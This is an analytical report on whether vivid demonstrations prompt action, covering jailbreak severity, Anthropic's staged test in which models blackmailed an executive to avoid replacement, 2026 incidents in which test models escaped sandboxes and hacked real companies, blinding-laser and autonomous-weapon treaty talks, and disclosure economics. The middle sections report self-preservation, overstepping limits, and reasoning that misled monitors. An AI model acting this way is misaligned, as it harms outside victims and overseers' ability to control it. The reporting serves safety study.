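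Some of this fatigue is reasonable, because the effort a jailbreak took is much better evidence of weak safeguards than a screenshot showing that it worked. Suppose that half of all models have weak safeguards, and that experts eventually jailbreak all of those and 95% of the rest. News that someone has jailbroken a particular model then raises the probability that its safeguards are weak from 50% to only about 51%. Now suppose that experts can jailbreak 80% of the weak models within an hour, but only 10% of the strong ones. News that an expert jailbroke a model within an hour raises the probability to about 89%.

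Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would make such distinctions. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A petrol bomb recipe would score low on the first criterion even if millions of people saw it. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so its value will depend partly on whether outsiders can apply it.

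In June 2026, the government acted on a report from Amazon despite any fatigue from three and a half years of public jailbreaks. By then, a model without safeguards could do serious damage. Amazon was a large company that officials already consulted, and its major investment in Anthropic gave it reason not to exaggerate.

Defenders of the showcases can reply that public boredom is a sign of success. Like a car's crash test, a chatbot test is useful if it finds a flaw before release, whether or not the public notices. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities while working with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers now pay strangers to attack their products, which few carmakers would have considered in 2010. The institute also found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, so routine testing can evidently work where a company is willing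 to fund it.

That reply is persuasive for the companies that do the testing but weaker for their competitors, since Grok failed at a cost of $24 in the same month that Fable 5 withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. It hardly applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove such a model's training to refuse and switch off any classifiers, and its developer cannot repair copies that other people already have. In late 2025, the institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only months before a similar ability is available without safeguards, though they can use that time to repair the flaws an attacker would look for.

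## A staged blackmail test in 2025 and real AI agent incidents in 2026

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Unlike a jailbreak, it does not require a person who wants the forbidden output. It matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by sending emails, running programs or using websites. In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4, that included a test set in a fictional company. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model often turned to blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

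### Blackmail in a fictional company

A month later, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read a company's emails and send its own without human approval. Anthropic did not tell the models to threaten anyone, but the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic also told the model to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company moving towards a global outlook.

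Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board could not be reached and that his likely successors agreed with him. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five possible responses, including accepting the shutdown and asking the executive to talk. It then sent him a veiled threat seven minutes before it was due to be shut down.

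Anthropic ran the main version 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Nine of the 16 models did so in at least 79% of runs, three in 51% to 67%, and four in 15% or fewer. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail in the main version, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. VentureBeat reported that leading models had rates between 65% and 96%, a range that leaves out the five lowest scores.

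The researchers varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Either was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When the emails said clearly that Alex would stay and the model had no special goal, no model misbehaved. This suggests that the models did not use the affair simply because it was in the inbox. In a second scenario, some models leaked military blueprints to a competitor. Direct orders not to do such things often did not stop them.

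The authors were open about the limits. They knew of no such behaviour in real use, and thought it unlikely that any of their exact scenarios would occur. Fortune (2025) quoted their explanation that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", while real work usually offers other ways out. The number of real blackmail attempts would depend on three things:

*attempts = tasks given to agents × share with no harmless way to reach the goal × blackmail rate in those tasks*

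The experiment measured only the last of these. If agents did a billion tasks a year and one in a hundred million left the agent no harmless option, a 96% rate would mean about ten blackmail attempts. If one in a hundred thousand did, it would mean 9,600. Measuring the rate more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

### Something visceral for policymakers

Anthropic said in its 2025 post the study was meant to give early warning and help researchers develop protections. A member of its alignment-science team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a writer for *The New Yorker*, that it was also meant to provide "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. Willison (2026) reposted the remark on his blog in March.

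The experiment could serve both purposes, and the remark came from one unnamed employee. The team would not have needed 16 models or a control condition if it had only wanted a good story. But the remark helps explain why the scenario used an affair rather than a duller form of misconduct. The experiment is also an unusually clear test of whether a vivid demonstration works, since at least one person behind it wanted it to be vivid for that reason.

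There is little public evidence that the blackmail test influenced policymakers. The press covered it widely, but no binding rule is known to have resulted, and few hearings, bills or official reports seem to have relied on it. California's AI safety law of September 2025 also suggests the test had little influence, because it requires large developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but not if the behaviour appeared in a test designed to bring it out. The experiment may have had more influence in private briefings or live demonstrations for legislative staff, which leave fewer public traces.

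The bicycle lock case suggested that people act faster on a demonstration they can check for themselves. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail test, so any programmer with access to the models could repeat it. Doing so would show that the models sent the threats, but not whether an agent in a real office would do the same, which is what people disputed.

### Chimpanzees and existence proofs

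Critics object that the scenario was contrived. Nearly every detail in the emails pointed towards blackmail, and a language model that has learned from many novels and films may have just continued the story. On this view, the result reflects how the emails were written as much as how the models tend to behave.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. The best-known of the apes, a chimpanzee called Nim, had seemed to put signs together into sentences.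 In 1979 his own research team reported that videotapes showed him often copying signs his teachers had just made.

The complaint about anecdotes applies better to the May headlines than to the June study, which had 100 runs per model and a control. The complaint about human traits is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote that the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", and Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that such a system acts "to preserve itself or accomplish what it thinks it should do". The experiment recorded what the models wrote and sent. Intention and self-preservation are interpretations of that behavior, and a model continuing a thriller could have produced the same emails.

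Defenders of the study can reply that it was an existence proof, so one genuine example is enough, even in an artificial setting. A single blackmail email, however odd the circumstances, refutes the claim that safety training stops models from harming the people they work for. Similarly, the EFF's machine showed that DES was weak by decrypting a contest message that nobody needed to keep secret.

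The comparison also shows the limits of the reply. A machine that finds one DES key can find any other, whereas a model's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. The blackmail test refuted a claim that the models were completely safe, but it did not show that they were dangerous in ordinary offices. The idea that the models were only continuing a story is not very reassuring, though, because an agent with a working email account can send a real threat to a real person as part of a story.

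Anthropic had some evidence against the story explanation. When told to assess whether it was in a test before acting, Claude misbehaved more if it said the situation was real. This evidence depends on Claude's statements about its situation being accurate, and a year later Anthropic had reason to trust such statements less.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solution. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber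 incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In September 2024, 22 months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model described a smaller incident of the same kind. During a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start, the model found a misconfigured control program, used it to start a new copy of the target and read the answer from that copy. Nobody outside OpenAI was affected, but the incident was a clear warning that a model given an impossible exercise might look for a solution outside it.

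The 2026 incidents caused real damage. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from a security-monitoring tool. Ten days after the first disclosure, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the breach had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had first said.

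Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It found three break-ins within two days and published them on 30 July. None had required Claude to escape its test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet even though the prompts told Claude they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three, and the company disclosed a fourth in September.

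| Anthropic model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model recognised that the target was real and stopped |
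| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access |

The fourth incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a July search, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

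In July Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet, those victims might never have learned of it. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, this time with internet access that the testers had meant to give it.

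### A model that wrote that nothing was real

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation, and in its written reasoning Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that assessment of the incidents on 9 September.

The main reason was a set of experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to identify them as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted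 evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to its 2025 finding that Claude blackmailed more when it stated that the situation was real. But the PyPI incident weakens the objection that the blackmail was only a story, because 15 real computers ran Mythos 5's malicious code even though the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

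The incidents did not confirm everything the blackmail test had suggested. No model was trying to avoid replacement, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. In all four, models were willing to cause harm to finish a task, and Anthropic had described milder forms of this in earlier safety reports. Readers who remembered only the blackmail would have been watching for a machine that protects itself, but the break-ins came from models that did not stop when they should have.

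In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to a real network. These rates also can't be compared with the 2025 blackmail rates, because the task, the prompts and the definition of harm were all different.

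### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search. It later resumed them with a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists new rules for outside testers, who must keep test machines off the internet by default, check this before every test and make sure the exercise can be solved. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than state that it has no access, since that may turn out to be false.

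OpenAI's technical report lists similar measures, including tighter limits on its research network, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. The responsible firms made these fixes, the first within days. The fixes also served the firms' own interest, because an agent that can break out of a test can damage the laboratory too, as OpenAI had learned from the 956 stolen secrets.

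A known weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning can mislead the monitor as well as the model. When Anthropic tested such monitors on its old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said the impact was minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal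 tests. This was stricter than the measures it had introduced in August, which suggests that it no longer considered them sufficient.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that news of the Hugging Face breach "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology". The federal government imposed no new requirements on the industry as a whole for more than two months. On 29 September, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, but the pledge mostly described what they already did. The next day, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks.

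On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that they asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives under its power to pursue unfair or deceptive practices. The documents would let it compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. The subpoenas, like the investigations of X over Grok's images, do not count as action.

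Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. If so, none of the break-ins made public from that day on can have started it, although CBS News' headline, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, links the inquiry to the incidents.

The inquiry's start date is uncertain. Walker also writes that the inquiry had been under way "for weeks", an odd description if it was more than ten weeks old. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say only that it began earlier in the year. The commission may have opened a general inquiry into AI products in early summer and turned it towards the break-ins once they were public. This would fit both the reported start and the contents of the subpoenas, but nobody has confirmed it.

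The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. He might therefore have wanted the companies' safety records even if no model had ever left its sandbox. The inclusion of METR, which evaluates models but does not sell them, is consistent with an interest in the companies' safety claims as well as in the break-ins.

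The cause of the government's response to the October disclosure is clearer, because models had reached the government's own websites. Within days, the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents. This counts as action if the government can enforce it. The break-in at Hugging Face did more damage but had led to no such rule in eleven weeks.

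### Victims and timing

Institutions did far more after the real incidents than after the blackmail test. Within three months of the Hugging Face breach, two companies had changed how they test models, the government had announced a reporting duty, the FTC had sent its subpoenas, and a public interest law group had sued OpenAI over the breach. Nothing comparable followed from the blackmail study in the 13 months before the breach.

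Legal claims generally require a victim, and the break-ins had identifiable ones. Hugging Face can count its compromised servers, and a court can consider who was responsible. Nobody could sue over the blackmail study's threat to a fictional executive. The study also gave companies no obvious fix beyond training models better and giving them less freedom, whereas engineers could respond to the break-ins by cutting a physical or software connection the same afternoon.

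Timing also helped the real incidents prompt action. Agents were much more capable in 2026 and did far more work. The White House had already issued an executive order on advanced models in June and forced two of Anthropic's models offline for a time. The blackmail study might have got a hearing within weeks if it had come out in August 2026. If the Hugging Face breach had happened in June 2025, when the administration was still mostly hostile to AI regulation, the government might have left the two companies to deal with it.

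A staged test can still lead the company that runs it to act. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed poorly in safety testing. The people who saw the results could stop the release themselves, so the results did not have to be vivid enough to move outsiders. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the breach, while the press and regulators were watching, so that real incident may have made it more willing to act on a test.

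## Weapons talks: blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

OpenAI could halt one of its own releases, but a ban on a weapon needs the agreement of governments that may want to use it. They often negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention is a framework with five protocols, each regulating one category of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

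Viral demonstrations did not decide the outcome of two negotiations under this treaty. In October 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, although few members of the public had ever seen one. In November 2017 a film about drones that hunt people drew a large audience, but nine years later there was still no binding rule on such weapons.

### Lasers and eyes

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments knew nothing of the technology and thought it was science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations. Sweden told the United Nations (UN) in 1987 that armies could already build a weapon that permanently blinded enemy soldiers,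 and again met indifference.

The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991 to check the facts. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what the beams would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared sudden blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. That argument works only if armies fire lasers instead of bullets. The experts also expected the weapons to spread quickly. Thirty-seven government officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting. Participants disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most favoured a new protocol.

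It was still hard to get governments to negotiate a protocol on blinding lasers. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention, but the conference was meant to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to leave room for anything else. In September 1994 the ICRC condensed its experts' findings into an eight-page brochure. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, so the campaign had a vivid image, though it showed harm from a different weapon. Medical associations, veterans and organisations of blind people joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one.

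### A sales leaflet and a rifle attachment

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. One of the main uses listed in its sales leaflet was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to disrupt optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

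Doswald-Beck credits these two products with ending the indifference of many ministries that had thought such weapons were far off. The products served as a quiet demonstration to officials and readers of the defence press. The laser ban therefore shows that a demonstration need not go viral to be effective, but it does not show that a warning alone can succeed. Still, the 25 countries had declared their support before the leaflet became known. The expert evidence may have persuaded them, although countries with no laser programme also had little to lose.

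The American position changed over the summer. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten US laser programmes. Human Rights Watch later noted that the government still decided in June to go ahead with the rifle laser. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and backed negotiations against them. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

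The Pentagon was also giving up rather little. When it cancelled the rifle laser in October, after the Army had spent $23 million on it, a spokesman said the weapon had little real value and its backpack left a soldier unable to carry anything else (The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*). The record of the other laser programmes supports this explanation, though it could have been an excuse, since the Pentagon had approved the weapon four months earlier. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one, and had sent two types to the Gulf War but not used them. American officials also said they wanted to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, which made sense if their own troops were likely to face it.

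### Four half-days in Vienna

The chairman set aside only four half-days for the laser talks, and a few of the most interested states settled the hardest wording among themselves. The protocol bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. The word "specifically" nearly created a large loophole, because France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, delegates spelled out that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions.

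Sweden had wanted to forbid the deliberate use of any laser to damage eyesight. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, so for other lasers the protocol requires only "all feasible precautions". Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification.

The protocol also exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser can disable an electronic sensor, but a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone this way is deliberate, so the exemption does not cover it, though a government could read the text differently.

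States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, nine years after the first warning, and it took effect in July 1998. That month Human Rights Watch (1998) complained that American work on lasers that could attack eyes was undermining the new rule. Since then, no army is known to have blinded soldiers with lasers on a large scale. Dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind someone only briefly, remain legal, although they can blind permanently at shorter distances.

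Doswald-Beck called this the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before its use in battle, but the Soviet Union may already have used blinding lasers. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a CIA report alleging that the Soviets used them against Chinese troops in 1969 and later in Afghanistan. The CIA has blacked out the whole section on these incidents, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

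### "Slaughterbots" in Geneva

Once someone activates them, autonomous weapons can attack people or objects without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on them in November 2012, and the CCW's parties held informal talks every year from 2014 to 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition of advocacy groups, was already citing the laser protocol as a precedent. In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, briefed diplomats in Geneva on the technology. According to The New Atlantis (2015), whose writer belonged to the campaign, his account badly frightened them.

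Russell was also the main person behind "Slaughterbots", a seven-minute film that Stewart Sugg directed for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the opening, as Crowder (2017) describes it, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, and the drone blasts a hole in a mannequin's skull. Later, swarms of drones kill lawmakers and student activists. Russell then appears as himself and warns that the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017).

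The institute released the film on the eve of the first formal CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which 86 countries attended, and the campaign screened it at a side event there, according to ICT4Peace. The film cannot have caused the formal talks, because states had agreed in December 2016 to hold them. Russell told Zeta Alpha that he remembered many ambassadors in the audience. In a 2021 BBC lecture, he said that the Russian ambassador had asked why they were discussing science fiction.

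More than two million people had watched the film by 22 December, when Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), criticised it. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that it worked as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Scharre accepted that the technology existed but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He added that terrorists could already get the basic technology and that a treaty would not change this.

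Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that autonomous drones were dangerous because a buyer could launch as many as it could afford, with no need for operators. They argued that a treaty could keep arms makers from producing drones on that scale. This addresses Scharre's point about terrorists, who can build a few drones in a garage but not a hundred thousand. It leaves open whether any government would order that many to kill civilians. Scharre replied that people who agreed about what was technically feasible could still disagree about how institutions would react to it (CNAS (2018)). A film's vivid depiction of such a reaction is not evidence that it would occur.

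### Real drones and a weaker verb

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their users had programmed them to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say whether a drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said that a person had to approve each attack. The institute released a second film before the CCW's December 2021 conference (CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021)), but that conference did not open treaty negotiations either.

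According to Choussat (2026), most of the technology in the first film existed by July 2026, including fist-sized aircraft and the ability to track people. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that armies have not yet adopted them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Before the CCW's November 2026 conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a new protocol during 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a deadline of 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At the conference, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal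 rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text.

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
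| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The parties now have two years to work out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. They have not decided whether the result will be binding. Fourteen years after the call for a ban, they have agreed only to keep working, which does not yet count as action.

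### Why lasers were easier to ban

Military value probably made the biggest difference. The Pentagon could give up a heavy laser that it had never used in battle. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and a drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Trager argues in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that major powers do not agree to stop developing militarily important technology, and suggests trying to limit its spread instead. Limiting its spread would address the danger in the film, where terrorists get hold of the drones, better than the danger of armies using them against each other.

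Blinding lasers were also easier to define than autonomous weapons. Delegates argued over the word "specifically", but they all knew what a blinded person was, and Norinco's leaflet had stated the weapon's purpose. In 2015 some governments thought that existing weapons were autonomous, while Britain said that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist (CNAS (2015)). The same drone can be under human control in one attack and not in the next, depending on its software, so inspectors could not identify a banned weapon by looking at it. Vague definitions also help states that want to delay, so it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement was sincere.

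Any party could block either agreement, and there are more parties now. Suppose that each state has a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others. The 44 states that approved the laser protocol would then all agree 64% of the time, but 128 states only 28% of the time:

*0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64; 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28*

Real objections are not random, though, and who objects matters more. In January 1995 only the United States opposed any laser protocol, and Congress and campaigners could press it to change its position. In 2026 the main opponents were Russia and the United States, and foreign campaigners have little influence on the Russian government.

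Viewers could dismiss the film as fiction, which they could not do with a product on sale, but this does not fully explain its failure. Factual reports from Libya and Ukraine did not persuade Russia or the United States either. Successful use in battle may even make armies keener to keep a weapon.

Fiction has prompted a government to act before. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether that could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. Reagan could have the story checked and then give orders to his own agencies, but the diplomats in Geneva could not do the checking for the states that opposed them or give those states orders.

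Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the weapons differed in all of these ways and the talks took place in very different decades. A search for bans without a viral demonstration will also find the lasers but miss quiet warnings that led to no ban. Despite the outcome, "Slaughterbots" may have helped build the majority for a treaty, but many governments had wanted one before 2017, and no one has measured how many changed their position because of the film.

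Talks on landmines at the same 1995 conference broke down in Vienna, even though mines had maimed thousands of civilians and were far more in the public eye than lasers. The laser protocol was the only one of the conference's two main tasks that delegates completed there, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Armies valued their mines, and states agreed on modest restrictions the following May. States that wanted a full ban stayed in the CCW but negotiated a separate treaty outside it, which they signed in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold wants supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to take a similar route. The mine treaty has saved many lives, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

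## Measured effects of disclosure and vivid evidence

Two treaty negotiations are too few to compare statistically. Software flaws are better suited to statistical study because there are thousands of them, and many have dated records of when each was reported, published, repaired and attacked. Economists have used those records to study whether publishing a flaw speeds up its repair enough to make up for the extra attacks, a question the Firesheep case did not settle.

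### Repairs under threat of publication

In the early 2000s CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon, normally gave a software maker 45 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, but sometimes somebody else published it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined CERT's records with those of the website SecurityFocus to compare companies working on a secret flaw with companies whose flaw was already public. They estimated that publication made a company that had not yet released a repair nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

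If the chance was 1% a day while the flaw was secret, publication would shorten the average wait considerably:

*1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 days; 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 days*

Users who installed fixes immediately would then face fewer attacks overall if publication multiplied daily attacks by less than 2.5.

Publication may not be the only reason for faster repairs, because the flaws that leak early could also be easier to fix. Arora and colleagues found that companies responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT disclosed. A trusted publisher therefore seems to add to the effect of publicity.

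Since 2014, Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has reported flaws privately and published the details after 90 days if the company has not repaired them. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let companies choose the publication date. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy page last updated in July 2025, counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline, of which only 95 became public without a repair.

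The average repair also became faster between 2019 and 2021, according to figures from Schoen (2022), a member of the team.

| Software maker | Flaws reported in 2019 | Average days to repair | Flaws reported in 2021 | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 | 71 | 11 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 85 | 16 | 76 |
| Google | 26 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
| Linux | 12 | 32 | 5 | 15 |
| Others | 54 | 63 | 14 | 29 |
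| All | 199 | 67 | 63 | 52 |

If the mix of companies had stayed as it was in 2019, the 2021 repair times would still have brought the average down to about 53 days, so the change in the mix shown here does not explain the improvement. But about two thirds of that fall comes from the "others", and Schoen warns that the team may have examined different products in that group. The 90-day deadline applied in all three years, so its introduction cannot have caused the change.

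Project Zero's results have no comparison group, and its reports are unusual because companies trust its work and know that it will publish. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other repairs. Since July 2025 the team has also been testing warnings without technical details. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report.

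### What attackers do with a published flaw

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare security flaws that became public immediately with flaws that the discoverer first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the firms, but also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the London School of Economics, Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the earlier end to faster countermeasures.

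Early attacks may do more harm than the same number of later ones because they are more likely to hit unprotected systems. The alerts do not show which attempts succeeded. Publication had a larger effect when many other flaws were being disclosed, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

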